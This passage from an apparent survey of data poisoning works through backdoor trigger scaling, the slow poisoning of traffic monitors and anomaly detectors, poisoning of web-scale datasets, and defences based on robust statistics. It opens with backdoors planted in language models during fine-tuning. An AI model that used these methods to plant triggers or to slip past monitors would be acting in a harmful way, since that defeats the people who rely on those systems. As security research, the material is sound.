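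Souly and colleagues also let the attacker choose the label, since the attacker writes both the request and the answer in a fine-tuning example. A spammer who wants a filter to treat a trigger as a sign of legitimate mail has to get messages containing it into the training set labeled as ham, which the class limit may prevent. The experiments don't cover attacks without a trigger, such as the dictionary attack, in which legitimate mail does contradict the poison. They also leave open whether a backdoor planted during a large model's original training would survive realistic safety training.

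### How strong does the trigger have to be?

Some triggers, such as a pattern blended into an image, can be faint or strong. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be when the attacker has little poison.

Their model has two equally common classes. Each follows a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much inputs vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share q of one class, adds a trigger αv to each of these examples, and relabels them as the other class. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. Since each class supplies half the data, the poison fraction η is q/2.

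The classifier gives an input x the score

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

and the sign of the score determines the class. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the squared difference between scores and labels. With fixed features, β is zero and the classifier is linear. With learned features, the squared term is available and u points in the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

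When features are fixed, the poison tilts the weights w by an amount proportional to qα. A triggered input lies a distance α along the trigger direction, so its score changes in proportion to qα². To keep this effect constant as q falls, the attacker needs

α ∝ q^(−1/2).

When features are learned, the poison creates a detector for the trigger by making β proportional to qα². On a triggered input, the squared term contributes another factor of α². The change in score is therefore proportional to qα⁴, which gives

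α ∝ q^(−1/4).

If the attacker has a hundredth as much poison, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger with fixed features but only 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. The table shows the trigger strength needed for the attack to succeed 90% of the time against a classifier with 93% accuracy on clean data. Strength is calculated from the approximate formulas for small q and given in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction.

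| Share of the source class poisoned | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

In both versions, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to q² when q is small, so a test on ordinary data would hardly reveal the attack. The attack's success rate is at most about 98.5% in this example when q is small. Learned features don't raise this maximum, but they let the attacker approach it with a weaker trigger.

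The choice of u is idealised. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, the response to the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the largest possible. They calculate that the −1/4 law applies once this figure exceeds about q^(1/4), which is 32% for q = 1% and 10% for q = 0.01%. A feature that only partly matches the trigger can therefore still make the attack easier.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism that explains why attacks in the language-model experiments needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents. But their laws relate trigger strength to the fraction of poisoned data, so at the same trigger strength, an attacker needs proportionally more poisoned examples in a larger dataset. Keeping the number constant while clean data grow a hundredfold would require a trigger 3.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger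 for their larger datasets.

### How clean data set the effective strength

The covariance of the clean data determines how much a trigger of a given size achieves. Its effective strength is

α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

If the clean data have a standard deviation of σ along the trigger direction, and v is one of the main axes along which they vary, the trigger's effective strength is α/σ. A trigger with α = 1 has an effective strength of 10 where σ is 0.1, but only 0.5 where σ is 2. Triggers are therefore stronger in directions where clean inputs vary less. Seddik and Seddik describe this the wrong way round in their prose, but their formula is clear.

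The formula also suggests that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their fraction when σ is very small. As σ approaches zero, the effective strength of any fixed trigger grows without limit, and the fraction of poison needed keeps shrinking. An invented phrase that never occurs in clean text is similar, so this limit may describe the language-model experiments better than the power laws do. The border of an MNIST digit image is comparable, since its pixels are almost always black.

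A trigger in such a direction is easy to miss by eye, but a defender who checks that direction with the right statistic could easily find it. At an effective strength of 10, the trigger moves an input by ten standard deviations of the clean data. An attacker can instead hide the trigger in a direction where clean data varies more, but must then make it larger.

Seddik and Seddik used this kind of hidden trigger in their image experiments, on pairs of classes from three datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The trigger pointed in the direction where the images varied most. According to the formula, a trigger in this direction is the weakest for a given α, so other triggers should need a smaller α.

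The main comparison used 10,000 synthetic training points and 5,000 synthetic test points, drawn from Gaussian distributions whose means and covariance were estimated from each pair of image classes. As q varied from 1% to 36%, the required strength closely followed the −1/2 and −1/4 laws. This confirms the calculations for realistic covariances, but it doesn't test whether real images, which aren't Gaussian, obey the same laws.

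With 1% of the source class poisoned and α = 1, the attack on the MNIST model succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Feature learning may not explain the whole gap, because clean accuracy also differed (97% and 85%), although the theory predicts about the same accuracy for both versions. On purely artificial data, both versions had 93% clean accuracy, and with α = 5 the attack succeeded 70% of the time with learned features and 33% with fixed ones. In a separate comparison, attacking a neural network also took a smaller trigger at every poison fraction when the network's features could change during training.

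### Can a defender tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

If more clean data won't remove a backdoor, a defender could try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that finding them is impossible without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

They demonstrate the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. The labels remain correct, but a classifier trained on these pictures tends to label other things "cat" when they appear with a hat. A well-meaning photographer could have contributed the same kind of pictures. An algorithm that sees only the training set can't flag the attacker's hats while accepting the photographer's, because the two datasets could be identical.

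An attacker may not even need to change the training data, because some natural features already work as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite a finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Every defence that detects backdoors therefore depends on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it:

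- Some defences assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones in a neural network's internal features. An attacker can design the poison to blend in there.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat does not fit this description.
- Another approach assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. This can fail when the poisoned examples have correct labels.
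- Defences like DPA assume that features shared by many training examples are enough for good accuracy. Real classifiers often need rare features too, so these defences can guarantee protection only against a small amount of poison without losing much accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. A feature's strength is how much adding one training example that has it improves the classifier's output on other examples that have it. They require the trigger to be stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

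Measuring strength takes a lot of computing. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 classifiers on random subsets of the poisoned data, each usually half the full set. They used these classifiers to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example. Poisoned examples should form a group whose members strongly reinforce one another. Finding the best such group exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search to score each example and usually removed the highest-scoring 10%.

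The defence was tested on eight backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, the classifiers labeled between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly, depending on the attack. After the examples were removed, they labeled 83% to 85% correctly in every case, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one to four percentage points. An earlier defence did slightly better against six of the attacks but worse against the other two, reaching only 71% on one of them.

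The assumption failed at first for one attack with 5% poison. A random half of the training set still contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% instead of 50% fixed this. However, Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

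A defender also doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. If there isn't, removing the highest-scoring examples discards legitimate data, possibly a rare but distinctive kind of input that the classifier needs to recognise.

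## How can an attacker change what the classifier learns as benign?

Detectors that keep learning from live traffic usually treat most of it as legitimate, so anyone who can send traffic can influence their estimate of the benign distribution B. An attacker can widen the range of inputs the detector accepts, or shift that range towards a planned attack. How much the attacker can change the range depends on the share of the data they supply, the statistics the detector uses, and how quickly old data stops affecting its estimate.

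### Widening a traffic monitor's normal range

The monitor that Huang and colleagues attacked on the Abilene network uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. A week of training data contains 2,016 measurements of the traffic on every link, one every five minutes. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions account for most of the variation. The monitor splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these four directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

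A denial-of-service attack floods one route through the network, which normally produces a large remainder. To shrink that remainder, the attacker sends extra traffic along the same route during the training week and varies the amount. If it varies enough, PCA learns the variation as part of the normal pattern, and the normal directions turn towards the route. Suppose a detector has a single normal direction, at right angles to the attack, and poisoning turns it to within 30 degrees of the attack. The remainder then falls from the full size of the attack to half, so a flood has to be twice as large to raise the same alarm.

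The attacker wants to add the most variance with the least traffic, so timing matters. Suppose the traffic on a link alternates between 90 and 110 units, and the attacker adds an average of 10 units.

| Extra traffic | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10 units all the time | 110 | 100 |
| 20 units half the time, at random | 110 | 200 |
| 20 units whenever the link is busy | 110 | 400 |

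In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed attacker adds traffic at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the traffic on the link where they enter the network, and adds more the further that traffic rises above average. The third attacker, who is unrealistically powerful, knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add traffic to any link. In an approximate calculation, even this attacker did best by adding traffic only along the route they planned to attack.

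The researchers trained the monitor on one week of poisoned traffic, then simulated an attack on each of 144 routes at each of the 2,016 times in the following week. The locally informed attacker raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by adding 10% to average link traffic. The all-knowing attacker raised it to 38% with the same increase, and to more than 90% with about 30% more traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues warn that so much extra traffic would probably give the attacker away. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported similar results from an earlier version of the experiment. Adding 4% more traffic doubled the rate of missed attacks, and adding 10% raised it from 4% to 24%.

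These rates are averages over routes that differ a lot. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that even the unpoisoned monitor left consistently small remainders on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. An attacker there needs less poison, or none, because the normal directions already cover most of the variation on the route. The simulated attacks also had the same volume on every route, so the averages may be different for attackers who adjust the size of the flood to their target.

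### Growing the poison week by week

A sudden rise in traffic might itself raise an alarm. An attacker who can wait can use what Rubinstein and colleagues call "Boiling Frog" poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heating water. The monitor retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged. The attack then works as follows:

1. The monitor trains on a week of clean traffic.
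2. During the next week, the attacker adds a small amount of traffic, little enough that most of it passes as normal.
3. The monitor retrains on that week's traffic, including the extra traffic it did not flag, so its normal directions turn slightly towards the attacker's route.
4. The attacker adds a little more the following week. The new detector tolerates more variation on that route, so most of this traffic also passes.
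5. After enough weeks, the attacker stops adding traffic and launches the flood.

Removing flagged data does not stop this attack, because the detector that flags it was trained on the previous week's poisoned data. Huang and colleagues tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The 5% and 15% rates significantly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the slower rates took many weeks but were harder to notice. In the 2008 experiments, increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

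The evidence for gradual poisoning is weaker than for the one-week attack because it comes from artificial traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene data, but normal traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They therefore generated weeks of traffic with a stable pattern, based on one real week. They argue that stable traffic makes the detector's task easier, so its failure there is a strong result. But a real attacker would also have to keep up with changes in normal traffic, and these experiments do not show how hard that would be.

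### Replacing averages with medians

The PCA monitor is easy to poison partly because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme measurements can have a large effect. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot change much, offers alternatives. One is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |x_i − median of x|.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a median of 3 and distances of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, so the MAD is 1. It would still be 1 if the 100 were a million. Multiplying the MAD by about 1.48 estimates the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. An attacker needs to control half the data to make this estimate arbitrarily large.

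Rubinstein and colleagues used the MAD in ANTIDOTE, their replacement for the monitor. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance, and measures distances from a version of the median for data with many features. It also calculates the alarm threshold from a median and a MAD, under the assumption that the remainders follow a Laplace distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues chose this distribution because the remainders in the Abilene data did not follow a bell curve, and a Laplace distribution allows for more large values.

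Without poisoned data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original monitor. When the locally informed attacker added 10% more traffic, the original monitor's trade-off between detection and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly, according to Nelson. In one example with 35% poisoning, the original monitor's main PCA direction turned sharply towards the attacker's route, but ANTIDOTE's turned only a little.

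The attackers in these tests aimed to raise variance, which is PCA's weakness. An attacker who knew the monitor used medians might choose different poisoned data, but would still need a lot of it to move a median far.

### A filter that retrains on what it accepts

The filter from the numerical example above can illustrate how poison accumulates over several rounds. It sets its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and the attacker wants it to accept an input that scores 4. In the earlier example, the attacker could add inputs scoring 4 directly to the training data. Suppose the filter now trains only on inputs it has accepted, so the attacker has to work up to 4 in steps.

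Each round, the filter collects fresh data. A share 1−η comes from legitimate senders, whose scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker supplies the remaining share η and gives every input a score exactly equal to the current threshold t, the highest score that passes. For simplicity, the calculation keeps the roughly one legitimate input in a thousand that the filter would flag. The mean and variance of the training data are then

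mean = ηt,

variance = (1−η)(1 + ηt²).

The next threshold is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z = 3.09:

t_new = ηt + z √((1−η)(1 + ηt²)).

The table shows the result of repeating this step.

| Round | η = 2% | η = 5% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 4.15 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 4.32 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 4.45 | 8.07 |
| Eventually | 3.48 | about 4.5 | no limit |

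With 5% poison, the threshold passes 4 in the second round, and the attacker's input gets through. The threshold stops rising when t_new equals t, which happens at

t² = z² / (1 − η(1 + z²)).

This has a solution only if η is below 1/(1 + z²), or about 9.5%. Above that, the threshold rises every round without limit. An η of about 3.8% is enough to raise the threshold to 4 eventually.

A stricter limit on false positives makes runaway growth easier, because the filter multiplies the inflated standard deviation by a larger z. The critical share is about 15.6% if the defender can tolerate flagging 1% of legitimate inputs, but about 5.2% if they can tolerate flagging only one in 100,000.

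The defender might not notice the attack, because it reduces false alarms. When the threshold reaches 4.5, the filter flags only three or four legitimate inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 at the start. A defender who watches only for an increase in false alarms would think the filter had improved, but an unexplained fall in false alarms could be a warning sign.

Using medians would make this filter much harder to poison. With 5% poison, the median rises to about 0.07 and the estimate of the standard deviation to about 1.06, giving a threshold of 3.36. More rounds don't raise the threshold, because moving the poison farther from the median changes neither estimate. The attacker now has to supply about 14% of the data to get a value of 4 through the filter.

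This illustrative calculation assumes that the attacker always knows the current threshold and that legitimate scores follow a fixed bell curve. Real data would give different numbers.

### How far can an attacker move a detector of fixed width?

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied the sphere detector described earlier, which accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and retrains on what it accepts. The attacker cannot change this radius. Kloft and Laskov justify fixing it by noting that operators usually set it by hand after inspecting false alarms. If the detector learned the radius from data, attackers could poison that too, as the filter above shows.

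The earlier formula, which requires at least n(e^D − 1) attack inputs to move the centre by D radii, assumes that the detector remembers everything, including the n legitimate points it starts with. Kloft and Laskov asked what happens if it remembers only n points and discards an old one whenever it accepts a new one. If each new point replaces an average old one, i attack inputs move the centre by

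D = i/n.

The cost now grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. For n = 1,000, the table compares the two.

| Distance in radii | Attack inputs if the detector keeps everything | Attack inputs if it keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Discarding a random point has the same effect on average. Discarding the old point nearest the new one keeps the remaining data varied, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack inputs. With many features, it moved even faster than under the averaging rule.

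Kloft and Laskov also tested this nearest-point rule on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute. For the attacks, they used 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The attacker had to replace only 2% to 35% of the detector's 250 training points to get an exploit accepted. An attacker can build the poisoned requests by joining pieces of real requests and putting them in a part of a web request that the server ignores. This makes the requests longer, which could attract attention.

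These attacks assume that all new data come from the attacker. If legitimate users supply most of it, their inputs keep pulling the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the data and the centre has moved by D. A new attack input lies one radius beyond the centre and pulls it forward, while a legitimate one pulls it back by D on average. The two effects balance when

ν × 1 = (1−ν) × D, which gives D = ν/(1−ν).

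An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. The size of the memory affects how quickly they approach this limit, but not the limit itself.

Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to supply for each exploit. The closest exploit lay 0.058 radii outside the sphere and required 5.5% of traffic, while the furthest lay 0.179 radii outside and required 15.2%. In a simulation with the furthest exploit, poisoning succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of traffic and failed at 14%. Supplying that much traffic could be hard on a busy website, but much easier on a quiet one.

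The exploits were so close to the sphere that keeping all past data would hardly have protected the detector against an attacker who supplied all the new data. With 1,000 starting points, a shift of 0.179 radii takes about 196 attack inputs if the detector keeps all its data and 179 if it doesn't. When the detector keeps everything, the number of attack inputs needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift, but this matters only for attacks that look very different from legitimate traffic.

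The limit of ν/(1−ν) assumes that the detector always accepts legitimate inputs. In practice, as the sphere moves towards the attack, it may begin to exclude legitimate inputs on the other side, so their pull weakens. Kloft and Laskov suggest returning the detector to a safe earlier state, or turning off learning, if its false-positive rate exceeds some level α. The limit then becomes

(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α)).

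For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, slightly more than before. In the paper's tests, 0.5% was high enough that normal operation did not keep triggering the safeguard.

The same reasoning explains why the retraining filter did so much worse. If its threshold were always the mean plus 3.09, without re-estimating the standard deviation, 5% poison would eventually move it to 3.09/0.95, or 3.25. This matches Kloft and Laskov's formula, which gives a shift of 0.053 times the original distance. The attacker would need about 23% of the data to move the threshold to 4, compared with 3.8% when the filter also re-estimates the standard deviation. Monitoring false positives also works better for the sphere, because its false positives rise as it moves, while the filter's fall as its range widens.

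### Getting legitimate traffic blocked

Attackers can also teach a detector to reject harmless inputs, which is called an allergy attack. Chung and Mok's attack on the worm-blocking system Autograph, described earlier, is an example. Huang and colleagues note that the attacker can target one resource, such as a web page, by imitating requests for it.

Newsome and colleagues achieved a similar result against Polygraph, the virus detector from an earlier example. One part of Polygraph scores features separately, somewhat as SpamBayes scores words. When an attacker adds features of ordinary traffic to malicious samples, the detector starts to block ordinary traffic with those features. The samples are malicious, so labeling them correctly does not prevent the attack.

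In both cases, the attacker copies part of B into the data the defender uses to learn about the malicious distribution M. A defender can test each new rule against stored legitimate traffic, much as the RONI defence tests new emails against stored mail. This test has the same weakness, since it could miss a rule against a page that is new or rarely visited.

### Planting examples that look benign

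If a system collects benign examples from outsiders, an attacker can contribute some, as the spammer does with the harmless message about watches. Barreno and colleagues point out that this works only if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the real campaign starts, and that words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", are hard to make look benign.

Security companies collect files from many sources, including feeds that accept samples from outsiders. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2021) shows how an attacker could use these feeds to plant a backdoor. The attacker gives harmless programs an unusual combination of feature values and submits them. The company's analysis correctly labels them benign, so the attacker doesn't need to control any labels. A classifier that trains on them may learn that the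 combination indicates a benign file, and the attacker can then add it to malware. The paper demonstrates the attack on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

Most labeling procedures allow this attack, because each planted file is harmless and correctly labeled. The attack also avoids the class limit, which applies when outsiders can create only malicious data. The planted files change the defender's sample of benign software, even though hardly anyone else uses them.

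User reports give the attacker control over labels instead. Suppose a mail service labels a newsletter based on these reports. Of the newsletter's 100,000 recipients, 30 mark it as spam and 50 as legitimate. An attacker with 40 accounts could make the spam reports a majority, although these accounts are only 0.04% of the readership. The relevant poison fraction is the attacker's share of the reports, which can be much larger than their share of the mail or the users.

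Honest users may not correct the resulting errors. Huang and colleagues note that people are likely to see and report spam in their inbox but less likely to notice legitimate messages in the spam folder. A filter that wrongly blocks the newsletter will therefore receive few corrections.

Datasets collected from the web give attackers another route, because a page can change between the time someone selects it and the time someone else downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways to exploit this, one of which uses expired domains. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the registration of one of the domains lapses, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. The researchers estimated that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M,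 or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

Other datasets use periodic copies of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia articles. An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can make a harmful edit just before then. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the copy will still contain it.

To defend against the first attack, the dataset's publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. But this also discards benign images that a website's owner has resized or saved in another format.

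### Change without an attacker

Natural drift, such as a change in the software a company uses, doesn't depend on the classifier, and a defender should usually retrain to follow it.

Legitimate users may also respond to the classifier. Strategic classification is the study of people who spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision. For example, shops might remove the word "free" from their newsletters because spam filters penalise it. Suppose the word appears in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so its raw SpamBayes score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. If the shops' changes reduce the 5% to 1%, the score rises to 0.95. The few legitimate senders who still use the word are now more likely to have their mail blocked, which gives them a reason to drop it too.

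The shops send legitimate mail and are not attacking the filter. Their response changes B itself, whereas a poisoner may change only the defender's estimate of B. Both can create a cycle in which the classifier affects its future training data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. It uses three quantities:

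- ε limits how far the data move, on average, when the classifier's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, which measures how strongly the data determine the best parameters.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

If

ε < γ/β,

each round of retraining changes the parameters by less than the round before, and the process approaches a single stable point. At that point, the classifier is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

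The sphere detector learns the average of its data, which amounts to minimising half the squared distance to the data. For this loss, γ and β are both 1, so retraining settles if ε < 1. If an attacker places a share η of the data at a fixed distance from the average, moving the average by one unit moves that share by one unit. The data therefore move by η on average, so ε = η, and retraining settles for any η below 100%. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's finding that the attacker's progress has a limit unless they supply all the data. A filter that also learns the spread responds more strongly to the same poison, which is why its threshold can grow without limit once poison makes up about 9.5% of the data.

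A classifier can stop changing under retraining and still miss attacks. With 5% poison, the retraining filter settles at a threshold of 4.5, which is correct for the data it receives but lets the attack through. The performative prediction result guarantees that retraining will stop changing the classifier, so a defender can't conclude from a steady threshold that the data is clean.

### Why following drift leaves room for slow poisoning

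Suppose the average score of legitimate inputs rises by 0.05 a week, or 1 over 20 weeks, because a company gradually adopts new software. If the filter keeps its original threshold of 3.09, it will then flag about 1.8% of legitimate inputs, 18 times its limit of 0.1%. To get back to that limit, it has to raise the threshold to about 4.09. An input that scores 4 will then pass, even if no attacker has influenced the filter.

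An attacker who can raise the estimated average by 0.05 a week can produce the same change in the threshold as harmless drift. A filter that uses only this estimate cannot respond differently to the two. Rubinstein and colleagues say that detecting anomalies in changing data is hard partly because harmless drift is difficult to distinguish from poisoning. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation on the same problem, describes poisoning as a way to create drift with harmless-looking inputs. It estimates the minimum number of such inputs an attacker would need against several standard detectors, which could help a defender judge whether a detector is safe enough to use.

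A longer memory slows the attacker but also makes the detector slower to follow real changes. Suppose a detector has averaged a million legitimate inputs when their true average changes permanently. If it keeps every input, its estimate needs another million inputs to move halfway to the new average. If it keeps only the last 10,000, it catches up after 10,000 inputs. But an attacker who supplies all the new data can then move a sphere detector by one radius with 10,000 inputs, instead of the about 1.7 million needed when the detector keeps everything.

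Training only on accepted inputs also favours patient attackers, because the detector can adapt only to gradual changes, which they will imitate. If a new legitimate service suddenly produces inputs far above the threshold, the detector flags them and never learns from them, but if the same change happens gradually, most of the inputs pass and the detector adapts. Someone can check the flagged inputs and return the legitimate ones to the training data, but this takes time and gives the attacker a chance to fool the person checking.

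Robust statistics involve a similar compromise, because they give little weight to any small group of unusual inputs, including legitimate ones. Suppose a new backup service, which staff have confirmed is legitimate, produces 3% of benign traffic, and its inputs all score 3.5. A filter that uses the mean and standard deviation raises its threshold to about 3.66 and accepts them. The version that uses medians raises its threshold only to about 3.24 and flags them all, producing 30 times as many false positives as its budget allows. The defender would have to make an exception for the service, which an attacker might then try to imitate.

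Kloft and Laskov discuss a defence that trains many small models on different parts of the data and rejects anything that some of them flag as unusual. An updated version uses older models to check the data for newer ones. An attacker who knows these models can still design inputs that all of them accept, and use those inputs to poison the next model.

A defender can also limit how far the detector may move before someone reviews it. For instance, they could require approval to raise the filter's threshold above 3.9. This would block the input that scores 4, however slowly the attacker works. With legitimate drift of 0.05 a week, the filter would need a review after about 16 weeks, or sooner if an attacker was also pushing the threshold up. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the recent inputs reflect a real change in legitimate use, which may be difficult when the poison is harmless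 in itself, like some extra traffic on a busy link.

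## Do the assumed attacker powers match real attackers?

The attacks in earlier sections assume particular powers, such as supplying 3% of the training data or knowing every weight in the classifier. A defender who overestimates attackers' powers may block legitimate mail needlessly, while one who underestimates them will miss attacks. Surveys of deployed systems and studies of actual attacks give some idea of which powers are common, although neither can rule out attacks that nobody noticed.

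### What can outsiders reach?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked in an anonymous questionnaire whether people outside the company could access a project's training data, model, inputs and outputs. About 72% of participants said outsiders could not access the training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

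An attacker who can't reach a company's training data may still be able to tamper with any public sources it comes from. Among participants whose training data was closed, 47% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 17% got more than half of their data from public sources.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with published surveys of attack research, which mostly cover image classifiers.

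| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Participants who get this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

Most papers assume that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the data, but few participants get that share from public sources. Even the last column probably overstates what an attacker could do. If a company takes 40% of its data from the web, a single attacker is unlikely to control all those pages. The $60 purchase of expired domains described earlier would have reached only 0.01% of a dataset collected entirely from the web. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend more research on attackers who can alter less than 10%.

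Email fits these categories badly. Anyone can add to a spam filter's training data by sending a message, yet the filter's owner could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to that data and that none of it comes from public sources.

Evasion needs less access than poisoning. Only 4.1% of participants let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs, but another 34.6% let them submit inputs without seeing the model. The number of permitted inputs was usually either very small or unlimited. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the eleven evasion papers in the comparison needed a number in that range.

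Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the later inputs, which an attacker could use to plant and trigger a backdoor. However, 48% further trained someone else's model, so an attacker could plant the backdoor in that model instead.

These figures describe AI projects in general. Only about one participant in seven worked at a cybersecurity company, and most companies were in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%. Participants could report only the routes they knew about, so real attackers may have more access than the survey suggests.

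### What have attackers done?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for attackers who use the gradient methods common in research. It found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures of AI systems.

They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to find websites that steal passwords by imitating real companies. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives counts for what appears to be the same case, including 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. These tricks defeated the part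 of the system that compares logos, but other parts still worked.

A phishing page has to resemble a benign page closely enough to fool a person, which limits how far the attacker can distort it. Within that limit, the attacker can try blurring a logo so that the detector fails to recognise it but a person still accepts it. This doesn't require any knowledge of the detector's weights.

The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the title suggests. The detector was uncertain about the 9,000 pages, but a gradient attack can aim for a confident wrong answer, as in the PDF experiments. Pages from a successful attack of that kind would not have reached the experts. An incident database similarly omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged in a presentation that they cannot yet prove the claim.

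In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing emails that had passed every layer of security at five companies and were reported by employees over ten months. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website shows harmless content to security scanners and the real phishing page to victims. Cloaking lets an attacker give the classifier a genuinely benign input, so a better decision boundary would not help. The sample is selective, because it includes only emails that employees recognised as phishing.

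Attackers usually have to defeat more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many inputs. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may struggle to tell which change to a message affected it.

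Skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 inputs and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The contest ranked teams by number of inputs, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so an attacker who values their time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

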